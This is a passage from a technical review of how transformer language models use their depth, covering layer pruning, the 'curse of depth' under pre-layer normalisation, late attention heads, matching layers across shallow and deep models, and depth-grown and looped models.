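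The data and objective used to select layers also affect which ones are removed. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026; not the Kim team that trained gated models) pruned Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in two ways. Selecting layers by perplexity on web text mostly removed neighbouring layers in the middle and later part of the stack. Selecting them by the model's preference for the right answer to commonsense questions removed layers scattered more widely.

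Seven layers were removed from Qwen3 8B, chosen because removing each one alone did the least damage. Average perplexity rose from 15.6 to 25.4 when that damage was measured on web text, and to 7,165 when it was measured on the commonsense questions. The second model still averaged 55.4% on six multiple-choice and yes/no tests, compared with 74.1% for the intact model and about 37.5% for random guessing. It kept about half of the intact model's advantage over guessing even though it could hardly predict text, so scoring well above chance on such tests is poor evidence that the missing layers had no function.

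Complicated search methods helped less than the choice of objective and data. Kim and colleagues tried seven methods for choosing which seven layers to remove from Llama 3.1 8B. When the methods used web text to choose, all seven gave an average perplexity between 19.6 and 21.0. The researchers changed the objective and the data together, so their experiment can't show which one changed the choice of layers.

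*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) found a similar conflict between two scores. Block influence tended to select deep layers for removal, which better preserved task performance, while the other score tended to select middle layers, which better preserved text prediction. Removing four layers from the end without repair severely damaged text prediction, raising perplexity to 62 in a Mistral model and 2,467 in a Qwen model.

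### Similarity produced by addition

Deep layers have a low block influence partly because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to everything already there. After l layers the stream has length √l, so the cosine between the next layer's input and output is √(l/(l+1)). The block influence is 0.29 after one layer, 0.05 after ten and 0.02 after thirty, even though every layer adds the same amount of new information. A method that removes the layers with the lowest scores would take the deepest ones first.

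Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, extend this point from neighbouring layers to the whole stack. Let ρ(k) be the average similarity between layers k apart, measured by how similarly they arrange the same set of texts. Their effective depth is

D = L / (1 + 2 · Σₖ (1 − k/L) · ρ(k)), summed over k = 1 to L−1.

D equals L if the layers have nothing in common and 1 if they are all the same. When each layer adds an equally large, unrelated update, D is 2L/(L+1), which is less than 2 however deep the model is.

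This reference value is 1.94 for a 32-layer model. Llama 3.1 8B has an effective depth of about 1.5, but that doesn't mean it uses only one or two layers. The same architecture with random weights has a value of about 1.1, so the low number can't mean that training left layers idle. Effective depth was below the reference value in 15 of 16 models, mainly because different layers make similar updates.

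Gahtan and colleagues also found that their measure was a poor guide to which individual layers to prune. Similarity between residual streams is a different property from tolerance of layer deletion, even though pruning methods often use similarity to predict tolerance.

### The curse of depth

The order of normalisation and addition may explain why deep layers are weak. Most current models use pre-layer normalisation (pre-LN), which rescales the input to each sublayer but not the residual stream itself. The stream tends to grow with depth, while the sublayers' inputs stay the same size. A late layer therefore changes the stream's direction less than an early layer with an output of the same size.

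Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this leaves many deep layers close to the identity, meaning that they pass their input on almost unchanged. (This is a third team whose first author is named Sun.) If a sublayer computes y = x + f(Norm(x)), its derivative is

∂y/∂x = I + (∂f/∂Norm) · (∂Norm/∂x),

where I is the identity matrix. Normalisation divides x by its size, σ, so the last factor shrinks in proportion to 1/σ. As the stream grows, the second term becomes small and the derivative approaches I.

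How fast this happens depends on how fast σ grows. The paper's abstract describes the variance, σ², as growing exponentially, but the theorem only bounds the growth between linear and exponential. In the paper's formula, each layer multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/σ, which adds about σ to σ². σ therefore grows by a roughly constant amount per layer, and σ² grows as the square of depth. Deep layers would still have less influence, but they would collapse towards the identity more slowly than under exponential growth.

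Experiments better support a role for normalisation. Sun and colleagues could remove many individual layers beyond the 18th from DeepSeek 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 2 13B, all pre-LN models, with little loss on MMLU. In BERT-Large, which normalises after each addition (post-LN), deep layers mattered more than early ones. Because BERT differs from the other models in many other ways, the researchers also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalisation. Removing early layers did little harm to the post-LN model, while removing most layers after the first did little harm to the pre-LN model. This is good evidence that normalisation affects which layers a small model depends on.

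In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the number of layers while keeping the width and other architectural settings fixed. They replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation, and counted the layer as effective if the replacement raised the loss by more than 10%.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Other layers | Perplexity |
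|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

Deeper models have more effective layers, but these make up a smaller share of the total. The usefulness scores in the paper's text, 0.75 for 12 layers and 0.53 for 32, don't match these counts, though they also fall with depth. A layer not counted as effective may still perform a useful linear transformation, or matter for too few tokens to raise the average loss by 10%. The result is consistent with Csordás and colleagues' finding that the second half of the layers contributes less than the first.

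Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input of layer l by √l to slow the growth of the stream. They report better training results for models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. However, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that models with this scaling did not use their later layers discernibly more, and that the method concentrated computation earlier in the stack. Slower growth may therefore help training for some reason other than greater use of later layers.

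### Removing late attention

Deleting a layer removes its MLP as well as its attention heads, and in the last layer of Llama 2 7B, losing the MLP causes most of the damage. Men et al. found that removing the whole layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only the MLP raised it to 12.35, and removing only the attention raised it to 7.65.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested late attention over larger parts of the stack, in four models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. They used three manipulations, each starting at a chosen layer:

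- Freezing keeps the vectors of all earlier tokens as they are at that layer. The current token can still attend to them.
- Noise replaces the earlier tokens' vectors with random or shuffled ones of the same length.
- Skipping attention leaves only the MLPs running from that layer onwards.

The table gives the approximate point from which each manipulation did little harm.

| Task | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
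|---|---|---|---|
| Naming capitals, three models | After 15 layers | After 20–25 layers | After 20–25 layers |
| Finding answers in a paragraph (SQuAD), Llama 2 7B | After 18 layers | After 25–27 layers | After 27 layers |
| One-digit arithmetic, Llemma 7B | From layer 16 | Last 10% of layers | Never |

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that a model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then processes it internally. The boundary between these two phases varies between models. On SQuAD, Mistral 7B matched its normal performance under freezing only after 30 of its 32 layers, and it never did so under noise.

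These manipulations have different effects on mover heads. A mover at the last position can still copy a word from frozen vectors, but it has nothing useful to copy from noise, and it can't write at all if the model skips attention. In Llama 2 7B, the earlier tokens are ready for SQuAD after 18 layers, but the model needs attention until layer 27. Heads between these depths may be copying the answer to the last position. Their relative depths would be 0.58 to 0.87, close to the 0.61 to 0.83 of GPT-2 medium's name movers. But no one has identified the heads responsible in Llama, so the match is only suggestive.

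The capitals task suggests an earlier transfer. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France", the models answered "Paris" if the replacement came early enough. In the top third of the layers, the replacement had no effect and the models still answered "Rome", presumably because the information had already reached the last position. GPT-2 medium's movers for capitals lie at relative depths of 0.70 to 0.91, mostly within its top third. Either this transfer happens at a shallower relative depth in the 32-layer models than in GPT-2 medium, or their late movers only reinforce an answer that is already there.

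The arithmetic result is harder to explain. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token in a sum is essential, so the model needs attention throughout its layers. But noise in the last 10% of layers did little harm, even though it destroyed the information available to attention there. Those layers may instead depend on attention for a roughly constant contribution whose absence disturbs the MLPs.

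In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) suppressed either the attention or the MLP outputs of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, from a chosen layer to the last, and tracked the rank of the token that the intact model predicted. Suppressing the MLPs from a shallow layer lowered that token's rank by several orders of magnitude. Suppressing attention had a much smaller effect, and the rank tended to recover when suppression started deeper.

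In a separate test, they suppressed attention everywhere except at the final position and measured the predictions at two words in the middle of a prompt. Starting the suppression at a later layer again tended to change the predictions less. Because this test leaves the final position alone, it provides little evidence about mover heads that write the next token there.

The evidence comes from two prompts, "It would be a good idea to use this technique when" and "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods". Neither requires the model to choose between names or copy a particular earlier word, so a mover head would contribute little. Nishikawa and colleagues describe the experiments as exploratory.

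### Why a small average can hide an important head

Removing the last layer's attention raised perplexity from 7.60 to 7.65, an average increase in loss of 0.0066 per token. If the whole increase fell on one token in 500, the loss on that token would rise by about 3.3, and the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 27. A tiny increase on every token could produce the same average.

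Late movers and suppressors may well have such uneven effects, because they matter only when an earlier word is the right answer or has become too likely. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that heads with strong attention to the first token, a sign that a head is doing little, were concentrated in deeper layers and could usually be removed with little effect on performance. Removing other heads had more variable effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

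However, a high average sink score can be misleading. GPT-2 medium's negative mover L19H1 was the most important head for the name task but was mostly idle on the coloured-objects task, so pruning based only on coloured objects could have removed it.

Removing all late attention at once can also hide opposing effects, such as those of the name mover heads and negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small. Self-repair can reduce the measured loss further when only some of the heads are removed.

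Small average losses are therefore compatible with specialised heads in late layers, but they don't show that such heads exist in every deep model. A more informative test would suppress late attention only at the final position and measure the loss separately for each token. If late mover heads matter, the loss should rise most where the next token repeats a word or name from earlier in the text, and excluding those tokens should remove much of the average increase.

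## Matching the layers of shallow and deep models

Deleting layers shows which layers one model can do without, but not whether a deeper model computes anything a shallower one doesn't. In 2025, Csordás et al. and Wolfram and Schein tested this more directly by comparing the layers of different models. If a deeper model stretches the same computation over more layers, each of its layers should best match the layer at the same relative depth in a shallower model. If it repeats the shallower model's computation and then adds new steps, its early layers should match the shallower model's layers one to one, and its later layers should have no good match.

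### A linear map for every pair of layers

Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. The two models split text into the same tokens, so the researchers could pair the models' vectors token by token. They also wanted independently trained models, because a small model trained to imitate a large one might inherit its structure.

For each layer m of the small model and each layer l of the large one, they trained a linear map f to predict the large model's vector bₗ from the small model's vector sₘ. That makes 28 × 48 = 1,344 maps, which took 80 GPU-days to train. The error of each map is

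E(m, l) = ‖bₗ − f(sₘ)‖ / ‖bₗ‖.

An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and an error of 1 is no better than predicting a vector of zeros.

The errors formed a diagonal pattern, with layers at the same relative depth predicting each other best. Layer 14 of the small model, for example, has a relative depth of 0.52, which corresponds to layer 24 of the large one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the small one than a model doing entirely new computation.

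However, a low error does not rule out new computation. Suppose a map has an error of 0.50, and the large model then adds a new feature with a tenth of the vector's length, perpendicular to the map's existing error. If the map misses this feature completely, the error rises only to 0.51. Yet the feature could come from a reasoning step that the small model never performs.

The researchers also tested only one pair of models, both from the same family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied three more pairs in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They took only one layer from each smaller model and searched the larger model for the layer whose activations correlated best with it. The relative depths and predictions below are calculated from their layer numbers.

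| Smaller model | Layer | Relative depth | Larger model | Best match | Relative depth | Match at constant relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M (6 layers) | 3 | 0.60 | Pythia 160M (12 layers) | 4 | 0.36 | 7 |
| GPT-2 small (12 layers) | 6 | 0.55 | GPT-2 medium (24 layers) | 10 | 0.43 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 20 | 0.80 | Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 33 | 0.80 | 33 |

Only the Gemma pair's best-matching layers keep the same relative depth. In the GPT-2 pair, the best match has a relative depth 0.11 lower in the larger model. The heads of the name circuit, from the induction heads onwards, are also 0.13 or 0.14 lower in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, so the heads and the activations of whole layers may have shifted together. However, the layer comparison covers only a single layer, and the layers next to the best match may have matched almost as well.

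Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small up to layer 6, mapped its vectors into GPT-2 medium and ran the rest of the larger model's layers on them. The loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium. The larger model's layers could evidently use the smaller model's vectors, but they couldn't make up for whatever those vectors lacked.

### Neighbouring texts in 24 models

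Wolfram and Schein gave 2,048 web texts to 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the last token's vector at the end of every layer. For each text, they found the ten others with the most similar vectors, without training any maps.

Let N(x, f) be the set of k nearest neighbours of text x at layer f. For n texts, the mutual k-nearest-neighbour similarity of layers f and g is

M(f, g) = (1 / kn) · Σₓ |N(x, f) ∩ N(x, g)|.

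This is the average share of neighbours that the two layers have in common. With k = 10 and 2,048 texts, it is 1 if the neighbours are always the same and about 0.005 if they are random. The vectors can have different widths, and the models can use different tokens.

One of the texts advertised a series on ice climbing. The table shows how many of that text's ten nearest neighbours were the same in different layers. Layers are numbered from 1, as in the paper.

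| First layer | Second layer | Neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 30 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 10 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 30 | 0 |

At the earlier pair of layers, the shared neighbours included a quiz about a baking programme and a report on a Swedish prosecutor. Many of the texts ended by inviting readers to follow someone on Twitter, which may be the feature the layers detected. But that feature can't dominate at every depth, because the neighbours at Llama's layer 30 were ten different texts.

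Wolfram and Schein compared all the layers of every pair of models and found a diagonal in each case. Middle layers agreed across models about as well as early and late ones. The pattern held for other values of k, even when they used only the nearest neighbour.

To test its significance, they compared the average similarity in a band around the diagonal with the average outside it. A t-test gave a p-value of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷ for every pair of models. But this test assumes the entries are independent, while neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. They therefore cut each table of similarities into blocks of 5 × 5 entries and reassembled randomly chosen blocks 100,000 times. This preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers but scrambles the diagonal. The largest p-value was then 0.005, or 0.015 with blocks of 10 × 10.

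The diagonal depends on the input:

- On random strings of 100 characters, it disappeared. Early and late layers all resembled one another because they grouped strings by their last few characters, while middle layers differed between models.
- When one model read books in English and the other read the same books in German, only a weak diagonal remained.
- Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version had a strong diagonal on web text. On prompts that tested whether a model follows instructions, their later layers were much less alike.

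Later work on measuring similarity mostly supports using nearest neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that raw similarity scores rise with model width and with the number of layers searched for the best match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that after correcting for both, the rise in similarity with model size largely disappears for measures of overall geometry but remains for nearest neighbours. Width is also less of a problem for the diagonal, because it compares layers within the same two models.

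### How much a diagonal leaves open

The significance test does not distinguish constant relative depth from its main alternatives. For a model with m layers and a deeper one with n, the band contains layer j of the first and layer i of the second whenever

j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m.

The two layers have the same absolute depth at the lower edge of the band, where i equals j, and are the same distance from the output at the upper edge. Either pattern could therefore pass the test.

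The layers in the ice-climbing example are on the upper edge. Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20 are each 22 layers below the top, but their relative depths are 0.29 and 0.46. Matching by relative depth would pair Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13.

Wolfram and Schein provide better evidence for proportional depth. They found that the most similar layer in another model was never far from the same relative depth. But they also report that the first 15 to 20 layers generally correspond one to one, even when one model is much deeper. When they compared Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80, the early layers matched almost one to one, and the middle of the Llama model corresponded to far fewer layers in Mistral. The fifteenth layer is at a relative depth of 0.45 in Mistral but only 0.18 in Llama.

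Constant absolute depth therefore better describes the early layers of this pair. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of every size need to parse their input, while a small model can compress the more abstract work of the middle layers. Their explanation would fit the fact that induction heads tend to sit at lower relative depths in larger models.

Even a narrow diagonal would not show that the same heads sit at the same depth, because the residual stream is a sum and different components can produce similar sums. Falcon Mamba 7B, one of the 24 models, is recurrent and has no attention heads, but its layers also formed a significant diagonal with those of every other model.

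Some of the diagonal may also be unavoidable. Both models start from the same text and end with similar predictions, so the first layers of the two models should resemble each other, and so should the last layers. If each model moves gradually from text to prediction, layers about halfway through may match even if the steps in between differ.

Shared training may explain more of it, since the models probably learned from much of the same web text and all learned to predict the next token. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models trained on similar data have linearly related hidden states. If so, a linear map between two Qwen models should work well. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats overlap between the models' tasks as another possible cause. The diagonal is missing on random strings, which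 also suggests that the match depends on text like the training data. Comparing shallow and deep models trained on deliberately different data would help separate these effects.

### Smaller steps or averaging

"Stretching" could mean that a deeper model takes smaller steps along the same path, or that more layers make similar, noisy contributions whose errors partly cancel. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) tried to tell these apart by measuring how far each layer of the Pythia models rotates the residual stream.

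In the middle layers, the average distance each layer turned the vectors was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers in the model. This fits both kinds of stretching. However, successive updates were only weakly correlated, whereas small steps along a smooth path should point in similar directions.

The two explanations also predict different effects of depth on loss. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to about 200 language models from an earlier scaling study, with separate terms for width, depth and training data. The depth term was proportional to 1/L^α, with α = 1.2 ± 0.3. They then trained small networks to imitate a network of 128 layers. When all the layers of the larger network were identical, which makes the path smooth, α approached 3 after enough training. When its layers were unrelated, α stayed near 1, close to the value for language models.

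They conclude that most layers reduce error by averaging. But incomplete training on a smooth path also gave an α near 1, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms might produce the same results. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) proposes that the nonlinearity of attention makes the layers behave like an ensemble.

The first and last layers were exceptions, turning the vectors by close to 90 degrees in both shallow and deep models. Their work apparently stays in one layer at each end instead of spreading over more layers as the model gets deeper. This is evidence against matching a shallow model to a deep one by stretching the whole stack evenly.

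Liu and colleagues think the layers may still form groups with different functions. Extra layers would then enlarge each group in proportion, and averaging would happen within each group. In that case, a type of head could keep the same range of relative depths while individual heads moved around within that range.

### The change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B

The matching experiment was part of a larger study by Csordás and colleagues, which mostly examined Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems from GSM8K. They found a marked change near the middle of the model's 80 layers.

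In the first half, each layer's output was fairly large relative to the residual stream. This relative size dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and grew again only in the last few layers. The direction of the outputs changed at about the same depth. The earliest layers strengthened existing features, the rest of the first half mostly opposed what was already in the stream, and the second half mostly strengthened it.

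The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on later layers, but it changed the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The layers in the second half therefore seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another.

In a variant of this test, they skipped the layer only at tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on these later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. The logit lens output also began to approach the final prediction around the middle of the model.

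Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, which have 32 and 126 layers, showed similar changes near their middles. This is good evidence that the boundary stays at the same relative depth within the Llama family. In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers seemed to collect information without building on one another, and the model began combining information across tokens only at around layer 40 of 64.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) located the boundary in four sizes of Qwen 2.5. They used several markers, including the layer where outputs switch from opposing the residual stream to strengthening it, and the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The table gives their results for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K. The brackets show each layer's position, counting from 1, as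 a share of the total number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Switch to strengthening | KL divergence below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 22 (0.82) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 25 (0.93) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 32 (0.69) | 41 (0.88) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 46 (0.73) | 58 (0.92) |

By the first measure, the switch moves from layer 20 to layer 46 but stays at about 70% of depth in these models, which fits constant relative depth well but not constant absolute depth. In Llama the switch comes near the middle, so the fraction differs between model families. The second measure is less reliable. It differs more between the two 28-layer models than between the 7B and 32B models, and for a reasoning-trained 1.5B model it gave layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on harder competition problems.

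### Late heads that write only to the current token

Layers with almost no effect on future tokens can still contain important attention heads. A head can prepare information at one position for later tokens to use, or it can bring information to the current position for the next prediction. The future-token test detects only the first of these.

The name circuit contains both kinds of head. Its previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads write at earlier positions, while its inhibition, mover and suppression heads write at the final position, "to", where the model predicts "Mary".

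| Model | Heads writing at earlier positions | Heads writing at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0–0.55 | 0.64–1.00 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.26–0.39 | 0.52–0.83 |

In both GPT-2 models, the relative depths of the two groups don't overlap, and the gap between them is near the middle. This is what we would expect from the Llama results, although no one has shown that Llama 3.1 70B has the same circuit.

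Suppose the experiment skipped a mover's layer at every position up to and including "to". The model might then predict "John" instead of "Mary". But the text is fixed, so the next token is still "Mary", and the model processes it almost as it would have without the skip. The measured effect on future tokens would therefore be small. But when a model writes its own text, the mover affects which word comes next, and that word affects everything after it.

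The weak links between late layers are harder to reconcile with a suppression head that reads a mover head's output. However, Csordás and colleagues measured changes in a whole layer's output, which might hardly change if only one of dozens of heads changed its attention, particularly on maths problems where that head does little.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If extra layers let a model combine more intermediate results, harder problems should rely more on late layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

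d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ,

where eₗ is the effect on later tokens of skipping layer l. The score is an average layer number, weighted by importance. They calculated it for competition maths problems at several levels of difficulty and for questions that chain together different numbers of facts, with 20 examples at each level. It did not rise with difficulty in either set.

They also replaced a single token's residual stream with an average vector, layer by layer, to see how deep into the model that token still mattered. In an arithmetic example, every token mattered until about the middle of Llama, including those used in later steps of the sum. If the model had worked through the steps in order, the tokens for later steps would have mattered into deeper layers.

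Hu and colleagues likewise found that models did not consistently use more of their layers as tasks went from commonsense questions to school maths to competition problems. Models trained to reason at length did not use more of their layers either. Their better answers probably come from writing out more steps, each of which passes through all the layers again.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, partly disagree. They suspect that the earlier work missed a difference because it defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. Their test uses short family stories in which the model must combine 2 to 10 relationships and give a one-word answer, such as "grandson".

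In some of the larger models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the correct answer appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. In longer stories, information about a relationship also generally began moving to other tokens at an earlier layer. So models may adapt to a harder problem partly by starting at an earlier layer, which an average layer number would not reveal.

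The effect was clearest in GPT-2 and Pythia models after Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the models' weights on these stories. The models then reached answers to harder stories in later layers, but lost their general language ability. Lighter fine-tuning of the attention weights preserved that ability, but answers then appeared at similar depths regardless of story length. The need to handle ordinary text may therefore limit how freely a model can reassign its layers.

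Their results also bear on whether inference runs in universal stages. In every pretrained model, family words became readable with the logit lens roughly two-thirds of the way through the layers. The exact point was fairly consistent within most model families but differed between them. It was earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen 2.5 models.

Gupta and colleagues found that easy tokens, such as "the", reach the top rank in much earlier layers than hard ones. They measured when the current prediction becomes readable, while the depth score measures which layers affect later tokens, so the two results are compatible. "The" could become the top prediction early even if the model still runs every layer in the usual way.

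### Is the architecture or the training responsible?

A layer near the top of a standard transformer can't reuse what an early layer has learned, because each layer has its own weights. Csordás and colleagues therefore also tested MoEUT, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. They trained MoEUT and a standard transformer, each with 244 million parameters, from scratch on arithmetic problems. They trained one copy of each model to predict both the questions and the answers, and another to predict only the answers.

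The standard transformer used little of its second half when it also had to predict the questions, and used more layers when it didn't. A question's next number is mostly unpredictable, so the model may have been using its later layers to get the probabilities right. MoEUT used more of its depth in both cases, and the amount seemed to depend more on the problem.

Using more layers did not always lead to better answers. The table shows accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training.

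| Model | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

MoEUT was better only when it did not have to predict the questions, so the architecture and the training objective both seem to matter. This result is exploratory because the researchers judged depth use by eye from four examples, and MoEUT differs from the standard model in more than its shared layers.

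Fine-tuning an existing model had less effect than training from scratch. After 10,000 fine-tuning steps on the same kind of arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B used its later layers more, but only for the last one or two tokens before the answer. It still seemed to process the steps of a calculation in parallel.

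## Models built by copying or looping layers

Ordinary models of different depth usually also differ in width, training data or random seed, so it is hard to tell why a head sits where it does. The cause is easier to trace in depth-grown and looped models. A depth-grown model starts out shallow and gains layers during training by copying some of its existing ones. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each prediction. In both, researchers know which layers were copied or reused, so they can check whether this explains the depth at which a head appears.

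### Growing 36 layers from four

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) compares three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The ordinary one has about 3 billion parameters.

| Model | How it reaches a depth of 36 | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Trains all 36 layers from the start | 36 |
| Grown | Starts with 4 layers and adds copies, four at a time | 36 |
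| Looped | Runs 10 layers, then a block of 8 twice, then 10 more | 28 |

Growing saves an estimated 26% of the training computation, because the model is shallow for part of the time. At each growth step, the researchers copy the four middle layers and insert the copies directly above the originals. The step from eight layers to twelve changes the order from

0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7

to

0 1 2 3 4 5 **2 3 4 5** 6 7.

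The originals and copies then train independently. On the paper's schedule, the model reaches its full 36 layers about 69% of the way through training, leaving about 31 billion tokens for the copies to diverge.

The researchers scored all 576 heads of the finished model for induction on repeated random tokens and traced the twelve strongest back through the copying to four heads in the original four-layer model. Two of these four, L2H9 and L2H10, are the ancestors of ten of the twelve and already scored highly before the first growth step. The other two were weak at first and developed induction later.

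Every insertion continues the same four-layer cycle, so the descendants of layer 2 occupy layers 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 34, at relative depths from 0.06 to 0.97. Strong induction heads recur in layers separated by multiples of four, from the first eight layers into the later ones. Layer 2 was at a relative depth of 0.67 in the starting model, so induction heads would now be around layer 23 if they kept their relative depth. If they kept their absolute depth, they would all be in layer 2. L2H9 and L2H10 have nine versions each in the finished model, and ten of those 18 are among the twelve strongest heads. The original L2H10 still scores highly but is no longer in the top twelve, though three of its copies are.

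Every fourth layer of the model lacks rotary position encoding, which might have produced a four-layer cycle without any copying. But the ordinary model has the same design and shows no comparable repetition.

A copied induction head still needs the output of a previous-token head. A copy in layer 18 could use the output of layers 0 and 1, or of their copies in layers 16 and 17. This probably explains why the copies keep working, though the researchers traced only induction and function-vector heads.

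The twelve strongest function-vector heads have eight ancestors, and six of the twelve descend from just two of these, L3H13 and L3H15. The main induction heads are in layer 2, so the main function-vector heads sit just above them within each four-layer cycle. Yin and Steinhardt found the same order, on average, across the whole depth of ordinary models. In the grown model, the order holds only within each cycle, because late copies of an induction head come after early function-vector heads.

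The looped model has strong induction heads in both runs of the eight-layer block. They are the same heads with the same weights, at two depths that differ by 8/35 (0.23) of the stack.

### Whether the copied heads matter

The researchers repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations to test whether the models depend on these heads. They disabled 1% to 20% of each model's heads, starting with the highest-scoring heads of one type and sparing the top 2% of the other type.

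In all three models, disabling function-vector heads harmed few-shot answers more than disabling induction heads did, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. Disabling induction heads did more harm to the ability to predict later tokens in a text better than early ones. When the researchers disabled a larger share of the induction heads, both abilities suffered more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. With 9% of heads disabled, the damage from losing induction heads grew with the position in the text. It eventually exceeded the damage from losing function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one.

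These results show that the grown model relies heavily on induction heads as a group, but not that it needs them at so many depths. The researchers chose the 9% of heads they disabled (about 51) by score, not by layer. Disabling only the descendants of L2H9 and L2H10 in the upper half of the stack would directly test whether the model needs induction heads there. Each model also comes from a single training run.

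The unusual layout does not seem to have made the grown model worse. The grown model averaged 62.9% on nine multiple-choice tests, compared with 61.3% for the ordinary model, and scored about 7 percentage points higher on GSM8K with eight worked examples. The looped model averaged 60.5% with eight fewer separate layers. Evidently, a model of this size can perform well even if its induction heads aren't concentrated at one depth.

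A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that a model's starting depth can affect it long into training. The researchers trained models to name handwritten characters, which they could do by using labelled examples in the input or by memorising the labels. One model grew from four layers to eight after 50,000 steps and to twelve after 100,000. Over 40 million steps, its accuracy with each strategy stayed close to that of the four-layer model it had grown from. A model with twelve layers from the start relied more on memorised labels. These results are averages over four training runs per model, and they cover the models' behaviour but not the positions of their heads.

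### Cycles in the layers

The repetition extends beyond individual heads. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much the same team, studied 24-layer models with the width of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In the grown model and two looped ones, the size of the attention output relative to the residual stream rose and fell in a four-layer cycle, the same length as the copied or looped block. In the grown model and one of the looped models, each cycle also had a layer that drew directly on most of the layers before it. These models use rotary encoding in every layer, so missing encoding, as in the 3B models, can't explain their cycle.

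The grown and looped models also depended more on their late layers than the ordinary model did. Csordás and colleagues had seen a similar difference with MoEUT, their model with shared layers. Depth therefore does not inevitably make late layers weak.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that swapping whole blocks of layers harms grown models less than ordinary ones. But when Kapl and colleagues swapped single layers, accuracy fell much further in a model made only of four layers looped six times than in the other models. A looped model with four separate layers at each end was as robust as the ordinary one. The model without separate end layers may be less robust because the same four layers have to both prepare its input and form its prediction, so neighbouring layers have less in common.

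### What happens within each loop

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examine whether the stages of ordinary models reappear in looped ones. Their main measure is a version of the mixing score that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used for the three phases. They divide the entropy of each token's attention by the highest value possible at that position, so perfectly even attention always scores 1. They plot the score through one pass of the loop, along with any separate layers before and after it, and correlate the curve with that of an ordinary model.

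| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Ordinary model for comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
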